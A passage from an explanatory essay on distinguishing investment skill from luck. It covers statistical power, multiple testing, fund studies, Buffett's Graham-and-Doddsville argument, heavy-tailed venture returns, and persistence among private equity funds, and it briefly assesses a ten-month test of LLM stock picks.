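Tests of AI systems also need many bets to tell skill from luck. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. Each portfolio bought the five shares with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. They tried a simple request, a structured one that specified 12 measures and their weights, and a version in which people also corrected the models' mistakes.

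| Request | Average monthly excess return | Monthly information ratio | Ratio × √10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Structured | 2.24% | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| Structured, with human corrections | 3.04% | 0.68 | 2.2 |

With only ten observations, a t-statistic must exceed 2.26 to be statistically significant, rather than the 1.96 used for large samples. Two of the 12 combinations of model and request pass this simple test, both using Gemini. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found five that passed, after adjusting for correlation between months and apparently using the large-sample threshold.

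The test had very little power to detect ordinary skill. A stock picker with a yearly ratio of 0.5 would pass a ten-month test only about 7% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, they would need a yearly ratio of about 3.5, equivalent to a monthly ratio of about 1.0.

Low power also makes the excess returns of the models that pass look too large. Returns on Gemini's structured portfolio had a standard deviation of about 3.3% a month, so it could pass only by beating the index by at least 2.3% a month, or about 28% a year. A model that really earned an extra 2% a year could pass only if its measured excess return were at least 14 times that.

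The models also predicted whether each share would beat the index, which gives 350 predictions to judge them by instead of ten monthly returns. They were right between 55% and 58% of the time on average, depending on the request. These predictions are weaker evidence than 350 independent bets would be, because shares react to the same news. If most of the shares trailed the index, a model could also have been right more than half the time by always predicting that a share would trail.

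Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn that ten months is short and that the companies behind the models kept updating them. Waiting longer wouldn't solve this, because a model will be obsolete long before anyone has 31 years of its picks.

### The best of many

So far the calculations have concerned one investor, chosen before the results were known. Now suppose 1,000 managers have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the median every year. The chance that a given manager does so ten years running is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one does is

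1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

Clients will probably hear about that manager and not the other 999.

A test of every manager has a similar problem. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 are skilled, the test has 50% power, and 5% of unskilled managers pass by luck. Then 25 of the 50 skilled managers pass, along with about 48 of the 950 unskilled ones. Only about a third of those who pass are skilled. In general,

share of passes who are skilled = (s × power) / (s × power + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate)

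where s is the share of all managers who are skilled. If s were 20%, about 71% of those who passed would be skilled. The same record therefore deserves more trust in a field where skill is common.

One remedy is a test so strict that a manager with no skill would pass it only 0.005% of the time. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm among 1,000 managers below 5%. Passing requires a t-statistic of about 3.9, and a manager with a ratio of 0.5 would need about 90 years of results to have an 80% chance of reaching it.

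### Cowles and the forecasters

The economist Alfred Cowles tried to tell skill from luck in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). He studied 45 professional agencies, including fire insurers that picked shares and publications that predicted the whole market. According to ETF Trends, he tracked more than 7,500 recommendations and transactions over four and a half years. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, quotes his conclusion that even the best individual records were probably due to chance.

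In a follow-up reproduced in *Bibliographie financière*, Cowles extended the records of 11 market forecasters, in some cases to 15 and a half years. He imagined an investor who held only shares when a forecaster was fully optimistic and none when he was fully pessimistic, and compared this with always keeping half the money in shares. The best forecaster beat this benchmark by 6.0% a year and the worst trailed it by 5.6%. Cowles discounted the best result because one of 11 unskilled forecasters could easily do that well by luck.

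Cowles then traced the best agency's forecasts back to 1903. He had not used the years before 1928 to choose this agency, so they were close to a fresh test. Over the full 40 years, following the forecasts would have earned 3.3 percentage points a year more than holding the shares in the Dow Jones index. He thought this success was probably not entirely due to luck.

Three people had made the forecasts in turn, and the later two openly followed their predecessors. They never defined their method precisely enough for two people to apply it and be sure of similar answers, so it counts as intuition. But Cowles found that a simple written rule of buying after monthly average prices rose and selling after they fell would also have made substantial gains. So his evidence gives little reason to prefer the forecasters' judgement to a rule.

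Even 40 years may not be enough here. An advantage of 3.3 points a year would reach a t of 2 over that time only if its yearly standard deviation were about 10 points or less. The advantage of a forecaster who moved in and out of shares during the crash of 1929 probably varied more than that. On the other hand, Cowles didn't adjust for risk, and someone who sometimes holds cash takes less of it. In *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, Dimand and Veloce describe the same flaw in his test of another forecaster.

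### Looking for skill in a whole industry

Researchers can find signs of skill in a large group of funds even when no single fund's record is long enough to tell skill from luck. The economist Cochrane explains that luck alone should spread funds' average returns by about σ/√T, where σ is how much returns vary from period to period and T is the number of periods. If the actual spread is wider, some of the difference between funds probably comes from skill.

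In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) applied this idea to 3,156 actively managed US share funds from 1984 to 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, its average return beyond what a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market, small companies and cheap shares would have earned. To simulate a world without differences in skill, they subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's t-statistic. They used the same months for all the funds, which preserved the funds' tendency to do well or badly together.

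The table compares the t-statistics in these simulations with the real ones. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that 95% of funds fall below.

| Percentile of funds | Simulated, true alpha zero | Actual, after expenses | Actual, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

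After expenses, even the best funds did about as well as we would expect from luck if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before expenses, the best funds did better than their simulated counterparts and the worst did worse, which suggests that some managers had skill and others destroyed value. The evidence of skill is not overwhelming, since about 8% of the simulations had a 95th percentile at least as high as the real one.

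Fama and French estimate that true alphas before expenses have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. If these alphas follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 2.3% of funds have an alpha above 2.5% a year.

Finding those funds is much harder than estimating how many there are. Suppose a fund has an alpha of 2.5% and its yearly excess return has a standard deviation of 5%. Its information ratio is 0.5, so a test would need 31 years of returns to have 80% power. The average fund in the study had a record of just over nine years. With a record that long, the hypothetical fund would have about a one in three chance of passing.

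### Did the tests miss skilled managers?

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to correct for funds that pass a test of skill by luck. They estimated that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, and found almost no skilled funds by 2006. Over the whole period they studied, 0.6% of funds had positive alpha.

The method uses p-values. A fund's p-value is the chance that luck alone would produce a result at least as far from zero as the fund's own. If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose 375 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. If all 375 have zero alpha, there should be about as many zero-alpha funds below 0.5, for a total of about 750, or 75% of the funds.

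The method's weak point is its assumption that every fund with a high p-value has zero alpha. When power is low, many skilled funds also have high p-values. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds whose true alphas they knew. Among funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, the method misclassified about 65% as having zero alpha. Adding more funds didn't help, and even 200 years of data might not be enough.

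They also point out a contradiction in the original results. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% must have positive alpha before them. Yet the same method finds positive alpha before expenses in only 10% of funds. This is strong evidence that the method misses a lot of skill, though much of that skill may be only enough to cover the funds' fees.

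The simulations of Fama and French have a related weakness. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that funds with short histories sometimes contribute even fewer months to a simulation than to the real data. Averages over so few months can produce huge t-statistics, which make luck seem to explain more than it does, so real skill is missed. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues found skill too often. When Harvey and Liu corrected the Fama and French method, they found more evidence of outperformance than Fama and French had, but less than Kosowski and colleagues had.

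### Recent fund results

Recent results are still poor for most US managers. Ganti reports that 79% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 index in 2025, and that a majority had beaten it in only three of the past 25 years. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% trailed it in the first half of 2026. These figures come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from index funds, but it sensibly counts closed funds as failures, because leaving them out would make the industry's results look better than they were for its investors.

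The same company publishes figures on whether winners keep winning. If rankings were random, 25% of the funds in the top half in one year would stay there for both of the next two years. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that 49% of large-company funds in the top half in 2023 did so. A year earlier, *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, by Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski, reported 9%. Skill is unlikely to change that fast. More plausibly, many funds favour the same kinds of shares, which do well together for a while and then badly together.

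Testing whether top funds stay on top could easily miss a skilled minority. Of the 334 large-company funds in the top half in 2021, only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck. But if 5% of all funds were skilled enough to finish in the top half in 70% of years, the expected share would still be only about 7.0%, or 23 funds instead of 21.

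### Buffett's reply

The investor Warren Buffett accepted that luck produces winners, but argued that it doesn't explain why many of them come from the same place. In a 1984 talk called *The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville*, he imagined 225 million Americans calling a coin flip every day and dropping out when they were wrong. After 20 days, about 215 would have been right every time. The same number of orangutans would do just as well. But if 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, it would be worth asking whether something the zoo did, such as what it fed them, had helped them win.

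Buffett's zoo was the school of Benjamin Graham, who taught investors to buy shares for much less than the underlying business was worth. Buffett presented nine impressive records by investors from this school. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If success were luck, each school would produce winners in proportion to its size.
2. Graham's school produced far more winners than its size would predict.
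3. So luck doesn't explain its success.

The second premise depends on how many followers Graham had, including the ones who failed. Suppose that an unskilled investor has a 1% chance of a record as good as these, and that investors' results are independent.

| Followers of Graham | Winners expected by luck | Chance of at least nine winners |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 | 1 in a billion billion |
| 100 | 1 | about 1 in a million |
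| 400 | 4 | about 2% |
| 900 | 9 | about 54% |

Buffett said he had picked out these investors years earlier for how they made decisions, and that some had been among the few people working at Graham's firm. If so, the relevant number of followers is small and the argument is strong. But he hadn't published a list in advance, so we can't easily rule out that he remembered the successful ones best.

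The first premise also requires the investors' results to be independent. Buffett said the portfolios had little overlap, but different cheap shares can still rise together. Nine investors who all buy cheap shares are therefore partly making the same bet, and a good period for cheap shares could make them all winners.

A better test is how the school's approach did after the talk. Fama and French measured the return from holding shares that were cheap relative to the company's accounting value and betting against expensive ones. Their data happen to begin in January 1984, and from then until September 2006 the return averaged 0.40% a month before trading costs, with a standard deviation of 3.17%. The yearly information ratio is therefore about 0.44, and the t-statistic is about 2.1.

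This supports Buffett's view that the school had found something real, though it took almost 23 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.1. But a computer can buy shares by this rule, so even if luck doesn't explain the cluster of winners, their success may owe more to a good rule than to unusual judgement about individual companies.

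## Why rare, very large wins hide skill

Successful venture capital investments vary too much in value for a count of an investor's hits to be a fair test. Prencipe (2017), in *The European venture capital landscape*, studied 2,065 completed investments in young companies by funds backed by the European Investment Fund. About 70% of these investments lost money, while the 4% that returned more than five times the stake produced almost half of all the proceeds. An investor's record may therefore depend on one or two companies, which is very little evidence about their judgement.

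### Why averages settle slowly

Returns like these are heavy-tailed, and a number called the tail exponent, α, describes how heavy the tail is. For large values of x,

chance of a return multiple above x ≈ C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, multiples above 40 are an eighth as common as multiples above 10, because 4^1.5 = 8.

Suppose we want to estimate an investor's long-run average multiple. With thin-tailed quantities, such as people's heights, four times as much data halves the typical error. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, gives a rule that also covers heavy tails. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error in the average of n bets shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), so

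data needed to halve the error = 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much

With an α of 1.5, this is 2³, or eight times as much data, so an investor with 30 bets would need 240. If α is 1 or less, there is no long-run average, because sooner or later a single new result outweighs all the earlier ones together.

This rule describes large samples, and the average settles even more slowly in small ones. Taleb's figures for a simple power law with an α of 1.5 imply that the average of 30 bets has a typical error 41% as large as that of a single bet, compared with 18% for a bell curve. With 100 bets, the error is 29% for the power law and 10% for the bell curve.

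### How heavy is the tail?

Several people have estimated the exponent for start-ups. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies used two sets of investments that US venture firms made between 1969 and 1988 (*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, 2000). Othman used 1,808 investments made through AngelList, an online platform for start-up investing (*What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, 2020). Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture* (2015) lists 16 estimates from various sources, some of which its author worked out from summary charts. Many writers report α + 1 instead of α, so their figures are converted to α in the table.

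| Source | Data | Tail exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer and colleagues | 670 US investments | 0.90 | No amount is enough |
| Scherer and colleagues | 383 US investments | 0.97 | No amount is enough |
| Reaction Wheel | 16 estimates | 0.68 to 1.27 | 26 times as much, at best |
| Othman | 1,808 AngelList investments | 1.3 | 20 times as much |
| Prencipe | The 244 best exits | 1.45 | 9 times as much |

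Small errors in the exponent change the result a lot. Prencipe's estimate has a standard error of 0.09, and moving it by that much in either direction changes "9 times" to between 7 and 14 times.

A power law may not be the right curve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the returns follow a bell curve, has a similar shape but a thinner extreme tail, and its average is always finite. Prencipe found that it fitted the best exits about as well as a power law, and Scherer and colleagues found that it fitted most of their data on innovation best. Othman rejects the lognormal, though on the evidence of only one company. AngelList's most successful investment returned over 100 times the stake, which would be almost impossible under the lognormal curve that fitted the other returns.

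The tail can also get heavier as investments age. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 technology companies after they went public, and the exponent for the 13 most valuable fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. Many of the AngelList investments had not yet paid out, so their tail may get heavier too.

An exponent below 1 can't hold at every size, because no company can be worth more than the whole economy. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) uses 1.05, with the caveat that the highest returns of the past two decades were between 50 and 1,000 times the stake. With a ceiling like that, the true average is finite, but a sample's average won't get close to it until the sample includes several results near the ceiling. Nobody knows exactly how slowly start-up averages settle, but it is probably much more slowly than the usual formulas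 predict.

### One win in 30 bets

Suppose a fund makes 30 equal bets, each of which returns either 100 times the stake or nothing. An investor with no skill has a 1% chance of winning each bet and breaks even in the long run. A skilled investor has a 2% chance and doubles the money in the long run.

The unskilled investor has a 26% chance of at least one win (1 − 0.99³⁰), and the skilled investor has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰). Seeing at least one win therefore multiplies the odds that an investor is skilled by 0.45 / 0.26, or about 1.75. If 10% of investors are skilled, one with at least one win has about a 16% chance of being skilled. Among 1,000 such investors, 45 of the 100 skilled ones and 234 of the 900 unskilled ones would have at least one win.

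Knowing the exact number of wins helps a little:

| Wins in 30 bets | Chance if unskilled | Chance if skilled | Chance of skill, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 54.5% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 22.4% | 33.4% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 9.9% | 25% |
| 3 or more | 0.3% | 2.2% | 42% |

Even an investor with three wins is more likely to be lucky than skilled. Failure is also weak evidence of a lack of skill, since the skilled investor loses everything more than half the time. A standard test with 80% power would need about 980 bets to tell these investors apart, compared with 86 when skill raises the hit rate from 10% to 20%.

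The example is also generous. The best of Prencipe's 2,065 exits returned 139 times the stake. If his exponent holds for all returns above five times the stake, only about one investment in 2,000 returns more than 100 times the stake.

A bigger win isn't necessarily stronger evidence of skill. If skill doubles the chance of every large win, whatever its size, a return of 1,000 times the stake is no stronger evidence of skill than a return of 100 times. If skill makes the tail heavier, size matters, but not by much. For example, if the tail's exponent is 1.3 for skilled investors and 1.45 for the rest, a return of 1,000 times is only about twice as strong as evidence as a return of ten times.

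Most small portfolios also trail the average of the pool they come from, because they miss the biggest wins. Othman simulated investors who each picked ten AngelList investments at random, and 66% of them did worse than the whole pool before fees. Trailing the pool is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement. According to Wccftech's *AngelList Research*, earlier simulations by AngelList suggested that fewer than 10% of seed investors would beat a broad index over ten years, even if they had some skill at picking. *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) summarises AngelList's advice as backing every "credible" deal, but someone still has to decide which deals are credible. AngelList also earns fees from people who invest in its deals.

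### Comparing funds with random portfolios

Thousands of investment records together might reveal more about skill than a single record does. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) simulated a venture capital industry without differences in skill, much as Fama and French did for share funds, and compared it with the real one.

They used Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds. Their data cover 26,522 start-ups founded between 2010 and 2022, and 8,249 investors who made at least two investments. They scored each start-up by how much its funding grew:

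score = money raised in the next round / money raised in the current round

A company that raises $2 million and then $8 million scores 4, and one that raises nothing more within three years scores 0. An investor's score is the simple average of the scores of the companies they backed. Knicker and colleagues calculated separate scores for the steps from the seed round to Series A (usually the first large round), from Series A to Series B, and from Series B to Series C.

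They then built random portfolios to match the real ones. Suppose an investor backed two European health companies and one American software company in 2016. The computer replaces each deal with a random deal from the same year, sector and region, and averages the three scores. It does this 1,000 times for every investor. The random portfolios therefore differ from the real ones only in the choice of companies.

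The real and random portfolios looked very similar. About 18% of portfolios scored zero, and zeros were around two percentage points less common among the real ones. About the same proportion of each set scored above 5.

The researchers checked this more formally with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They applied it to portfolios scoring below a cut-off, then to those above it, and repeated this for a range of cut-offs. They found a small but statistically significant difference among low scorers once the cut-off was high enough to include a good number of ordinary portfolios, but no reliable difference among high scorers at any cut-off.

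They also compared individual investors with what luck would produce at the same rank. For the top investor, that means the best score we would expect from equally many investors choosing at random. For the investor ranked k out of N, the likelihood of a score M under random selection is proportional to

S(M)^(k − 1) × ρ(M) × F(M)^(N − k)

Here ρ(M) is the density of random portfolios at M, S(M) is the share that score higher and F(M) is the share that score no higher. The formula multiplies the chances that k − 1 investors do better, that one scores M, and that the rest do worse. Knicker and colleagues subtracted the expected score for each rank from the actual score, then divided by the standard deviation for that rank. Most investors were within two standard deviations of the score expected from luck. The top investors tended to score a little below the prediction for their rank, and the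 bottom investors scored about as predicted.

The researchers found much the same among 2,810 analysts who forecast the earnings of US companies between 2012 and 2019. They shuffled the analysts' errors at random among those who had forecast the same company's results equally far ahead. If some analysts were consistently better than others, the analysts' average errors should have varied more before the shuffle than after it, but they didn't. The best analysts did slightly worse than the best in the shuffled data.

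### Could the comparison have found skill?

The size of the next funding round is a poor measure of returns. To use it, Knicker and colleagues have to assume that start-ups sell the same share of the company each time. A company that sells 20% for $2 million and later 40% for $8 million has doubled in value, from $10 million to $20 million, but scores 4 because the second round is four times as large. Their rule also seems to give zero to a company that is bought for a very large sum before it raises another round. Each score also covers only one step. If a seed investor's company grows fivefold at each of three steps, it grows 125-fold in total, but the investor gets a 5 in the seed comparison.

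More fundamentally, the random portfolios contain only deals that some investor had already chosen to fund. Suppose 1,000 start-ups want money and would score 0.5 on average. Investors fund 100 of them, which average 1.5. The random portfolios come from the same 100, so they average 1.5 too. If investors had chosen badly and funded companies averaging 0.3, the random portfolios would also have averaged 0.3. The averages match by construction, as the researchers acknowledge, so the comparison can't measure how well investors as a group screen out weak companies.

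This is why the result is compatible with Jang and Kaplan's evidence that the companies a Chicago fund turned down later did worse than those it backed. A random portfolio already includes the benefit of that screening. If every venture capitalist were equally excellent at screening, real and random portfolios would look alike.

The comparison can still detect differences between investors, but perhaps only large ones. Suppose that, among the earlier investors with 30 bets each, 10% have a 2% chance of a huge win on each bet and the rest have a 1% chance. The success rate across all their deals is 1.1%, so random portfolios have that rate.

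| Huge wins in 30 bets | Real portfolios | Random portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| One | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Two or more | 4.5% | 4.3% |

With 8,249 investors, luck alone would typically shift the first row by about half a percentage point, which is more than the gap between the columns. So a tenth of investors could be earning twice as much as the rest without it showing in this comparison. The actual study would have a better chance of detecting skill that also raises ordinary scores. It found none, which is some evidence that investors don't differ enormously at picking companies that raise bigger rounds.

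The finding about top investors is weaker than it sounds, because the formula for ranks treats portfolios as independent. Venture capitalists often invest together, and a company counts in the portfolio of everyone who backed it, so portfolios overlap. The best of a set of overlapping portfolios tends to be less extreme than the best of the same number of independent ones, so the formula probably predicts results that are too high for the top investors.

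Knicker and colleagues say that their results aren't definitive evidence about individual skill. They also point out that the random portfolios ignore differences in access. An investor with a poor reputation may never have been able to join some of the deals in their random portfolios.

### "Only the biggest wins matter"

Many investors would object to any test that counts successes or funding rounds. Paul Graham makes this case in *Black Swan Farming* (2012), drawing on his experience at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups in batches. The companies it had backed were then worth about $10 billion, and two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, accounted for roughly three quarters of that. If a big winner can return 10,000 times the stake, an investor can back a thousand failures for each big winner and still end up with about ten times the money. Graham therefore calls success at raising money after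 the programme "the wrong metric". He thinks a batch in which every company raised money would suggest that Y Combinator was being too cautious.

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, make a similar case about public support for technology. They say that many failures shouldn't count against a programme and that the emphasis should be on its few big successes.

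Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows that under a power law with tail exponent α, the average win above a large threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. For wins above ten times the stake, the average is 30 times the stake if α is 1.5, and 43 times if α is 1.3. Two investors with the same number of these wins may therefore have very different returns, and an investor with fewer of them may end up richer than one with more.

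The evidence that great investors fail more often is less convincing. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) uses records from Horsley Bridge, which invests in many venture funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. Investments that returned over ten times the stake averaged about 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. The great funds also lost money on more of their investments. But Andrew Chen reports that good and great funds lose money about equally often.

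Luck alone would produce much of this pattern. Dixon sorted funds by their results, and when returns are heavy-tailed, the funds at the top will be those that happened to have an enormous win. In Othman's simulation, the best of 50,000 random portfolios typically returned about 19 times the money. Luck alone would also give good and great funds roughly equal loss rates. A higher loss rate among the great funds would be better evidence of a deliberate strategy, but Dixon and Chen disagree on whether the great funds have one.

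Graham's claim that fundraising has no useful relation to big wins also needs more support. He says he avoids calculating how many of his companies raise money, and gives the figure for only one batch, in which 33 of the 35 companies that tried had raised money.

The objection is a good reason not to judge venture capitalists by their hit rates. But it also makes their claims of skill harder to support, because an investor who counts only the biggest wins has just one or two data points. Making more investments helps, but Scherer and Harhoff warn that the total return still varies substantially even with a large number of projects.

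### Measuring the ability to find big winners

A better test would look at all the companies an investor considered, including those they turned down. Suppose an investor ranks 1,000 start-ups, ten of which become huge wins. A random ranking would put one of the ten in the top 100 on average, and four or more only about 1% of the time. This test uses all ten winners as evidence, whereas a portfolio of 30 random picks would usually contain none of them. One batch is still a weak test, because an investor whose top 100 were twice as likely as average to become huge wins would have four or more winners among them only about 12% of the time.

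Stern (2025) reports that the model of French start-ups correctly predicted the spread of results among companies outside its training data, including the most successful ones, and that this was also true for the venture-backed companies. In slides discussing that work, Nanda (2025) notes that potential home runs end up as a mixture of home runs and failures, and reports that models were much harder to train on such data. An investor who is good at spotting these companies will also seem wrong about most of them.

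Investors could allow for this by separately estimating each company's chances of returning at least one, ten and 100 times the stake. They could then give a company with a high chance of failure an unusually high chance of a huge win, and get credit if such companies produced more huge wins than others. If α is 1.5, returns above ten times the stake are about 32 times as common as returns above 100 times, so investors would get evidence about their ten-times estimates much sooner.

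That evidence is useful only if investors who are good at finding tenfold returns are also good at finding hundredfold ones. Graham doubts this, because he thinks the companies most likely to succeed at all are often not the ones most likely to succeed on a huge scale. One investor's record could never settle the question, but researchers could pool many investors' forecasts and check whether those who were best at predicting tenfold returns had also given higher chances to the companies that went on to return a hundredfold.

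## What a good record can show besides good judgement

Suppose an investor has made enough bets to rule out luck. Many people would then reason like this:

1. This investor has succeeded repeatedly.
2. Someone choosing at random would rarely succeed so often.
3. So this investor judges well.

The second premise is doubtful if we noticed the investor because they had the best record of many. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because an investor can beat a random draw without good judgement. Suppose an investor's reputation attracts start-ups with a 20% chance of success, when the usual rate is 10%. This investor could choose among them at random and still match the record of someone who doubles the usual rate by skill. The conclusion would follow only if nothing except good judgement could have produced the success, and several other things could have.

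### Being in the right place

The year in which a fund starts can matter more than who runs it. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average US venture fund that started in 1996 returned 6.7 times its clients' money, while the average one that started in 1999 returned 0.87 times. A mediocre investor who started in 1996 could therefore have a much better record than a good one who started three years later.

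An investor's record also depends on location and industry. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied investments made by US venture firms between 1961 and 2008 (46,013 of them, according to IESE Insight). About 20% were in companies that went public by 2016. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher. When the researchers compared only investments made in the same year, state, industry and company stage, this difference fell by about half, to 0.8 points.

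The remaining 0.8 points may not reflect skill at choosing or helping individual companies. Nanda and colleagues replaced each firm's early success with the success of companies that other firms had backed in the same places, industries and years. This measure leaves out how well the firm chose within its market, but it predicted the firm's later success about as well as the firm's own early success did. So firms that happened to start in a good market kept doing better in their later investments.

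Firms that had started in good markets did no better than other firms at choosing new markets to enter, which suggests that their first choice did not reflect a lasting skill. It also took little insight to see that internet companies were popular in the late 1990s.

### How early luck can last

Nanda and colleagues think early success lasts because it gives investors access to better deals. On the stock market, anyone can buy a share at the going price, but a founder with several offers can choose among investors. Hsu found in 2004 that founders accept lower prices from prestigious venture firms. A start-up's existing investors also influence who joins later rounds, and they like to bring in well-known firms. A firm that starts out lucky can therefore gain a reputation that brings it better companies, and their success then seems to confirm the reputation.

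The firms' behaviour fits this account. For each extra early success (now including companies bought by another company), a firm's later deals had about 4% more co-investors. The firm also became better connected to other investors and made slightly fewer of its investments in a company's first round, when it is hardest to tell which companies are promising. Changes like these statistically account for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained after the comparison within markets.

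This evidence is indirect, because the data don't show which deals each firm could have joined. Going public is an imperfect measure of success, because an investor who waits for a later round will back more companies that go public but will usually pay more for their shares, so the returns may be no better. The study also doesn't measure whether a firm shows good judgement in deciding which of its companies to give more money and which to abandon.

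The advantage fades with time. Nanda and colleagues found little of it left after a firm had invested in 60 companies, which the average firm would reach in its third or fourth fund. We would expect this if the advantage came from early luck, though a firm's best partners may also have left by then.

Investors disagree about how much access matters. The venture capitalist Chris Dixon, whom Nanda and colleagues quote, thinks success is "probably 10% about picking, and 90% about sourcing the right deals" and persuading founders to accept the firm's money. But Jang and Kaplan note that venture capitalists surveyed by Gompers and colleagues rated selection as more important than finding deals or helping companies.

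### Help and reputation

A good record may also reflect what an investor does after investing. Sørensen (2007) found in *How Smart Is Smart Money?* that companies backed by more experienced venture capitalists were more likely to go public. This could be because experienced investors help their companies more, or because they invest in better companies to begin with, which he calls sorting.

Sørensen separated help from sorting by using the fact that the company an investor ends up with depends partly on who else is in the market. A moderately experienced investor may get a very promising company if few veterans are competing for it, and a worse one if many are. But the number of veterans shouldn't change how much the investor can help the company. He estimated that sorting was almost twice as important as help. If companies with experienced backers were nine percentage points more likely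 to go public, for example, about three points would come from help and six from sorting. Sorting includes access as well as judgement, so not all six points can count as selection skill.

Better evidence that investors help their companies comes from a 2016 study by Bernstein and colleagues. They found that new airline routes that made it easier for venture capitalists to visit their companies also made those companies more likely to go public. The investors had chosen the companies before the routes opened, so better selection can't explain the improvement.

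An investor can help a company just by investing, because other people may treat the investment as a sign of quality. Suppose a start-up normally has a 30% chance of raising another round, but a 50% chance if a famous firm has backed it. If the firm chose its companies at random, about half of them would still raise another round.

A famous firm whose name alone attracted money would look skilled in studies that count later funding as success, including those by Jang and Kaplan and by Knicker and colleagues. But a famous name probably doesn't make an enormous difference to the size of the next round. If it did, the real portfolios that Knicker and colleagues studied would have looked less like random ones.

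### Do successful funds repeat their success?

Venture capital is a form of private equity, as are buyout funds, which buy control of established companies, often with borrowed money. In 2005, Kaplan and Schoar found a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a private equity fund's returns and those of the same firm's next fund. For venture funds, it was close to 0.7. Many people took this as evidence of skill, because performance persists only weakly among managers of listed shares.

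Kaplan and Schoar's data later turned out to have flaws. Kaplan returned to the question with Harris and colleagues, using clients' records of the cash they had paid into and received from 2,337 US funds. They compared each fund with others that started in the same year, then checked how often a firm with a fund in the top quarter had its next fund there too. By chance, this would happen about 25% of the time.

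| Firm's next fund | Top quarter again, by the previous fund's latest results | Top quarter again, by results known when raising the next fund |
|---|---|---|
| Venture, all years | 45.1% | 33.5% |
| Venture, after 2000 | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Buyout, all years | 35.4% | 26.5% |
| Buyout, after 2000 | 33.6% | 24.0% |

The columns differ because firms usually ask for money for a new fund three to five years after starting the previous one, or sooner in venture capital. At that point, the previous fund still owns many of its companies, so its reported return depends on estimates of what they are worth. Only 54% of the buyout funds that were in the top quarter at this stage finished there, and the pattern for venture funds was similar.

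Firms also choose when to ask clients for money. Of the 765 venture funds in the comparison, 82 came from firms whose previous fund was in the bottom quarter when they were raising the new one, but 125 came from firms whose previous fund ended up there. Clients may have refused to back firms that were doing badly, or the firms may have waited until their results looked better. Either way, a client who looks at a firm's record during fundraising will tend to see it at a good moment.

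Past success still helped predict a venture firm's returns. After 2000, if a firm's previous fund ranked in the top quarter when the firm raised its next one, the next fund earned on average 1.37 times what the same money would have earned in the S&P 500 index. If the previous fund ranked in the bottom quarter, the average was 1.05 times. But firms' first funds, which had no record, averaged 1.45 times. The difference between 1.45 and 1.37 could be due to chance, and Harris and colleagues suggest that experienced people who had left established firms may have started many of these first funds.

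### Separating lasting differences from noise

A correlation between the performance of one fund and the next can also mislead because consecutive funds from the same firm typically overlap by about six years. The same boom can lift both, and they may own some of the same companies. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, tried to separate the effects of this overlap from lasting differences between firms.

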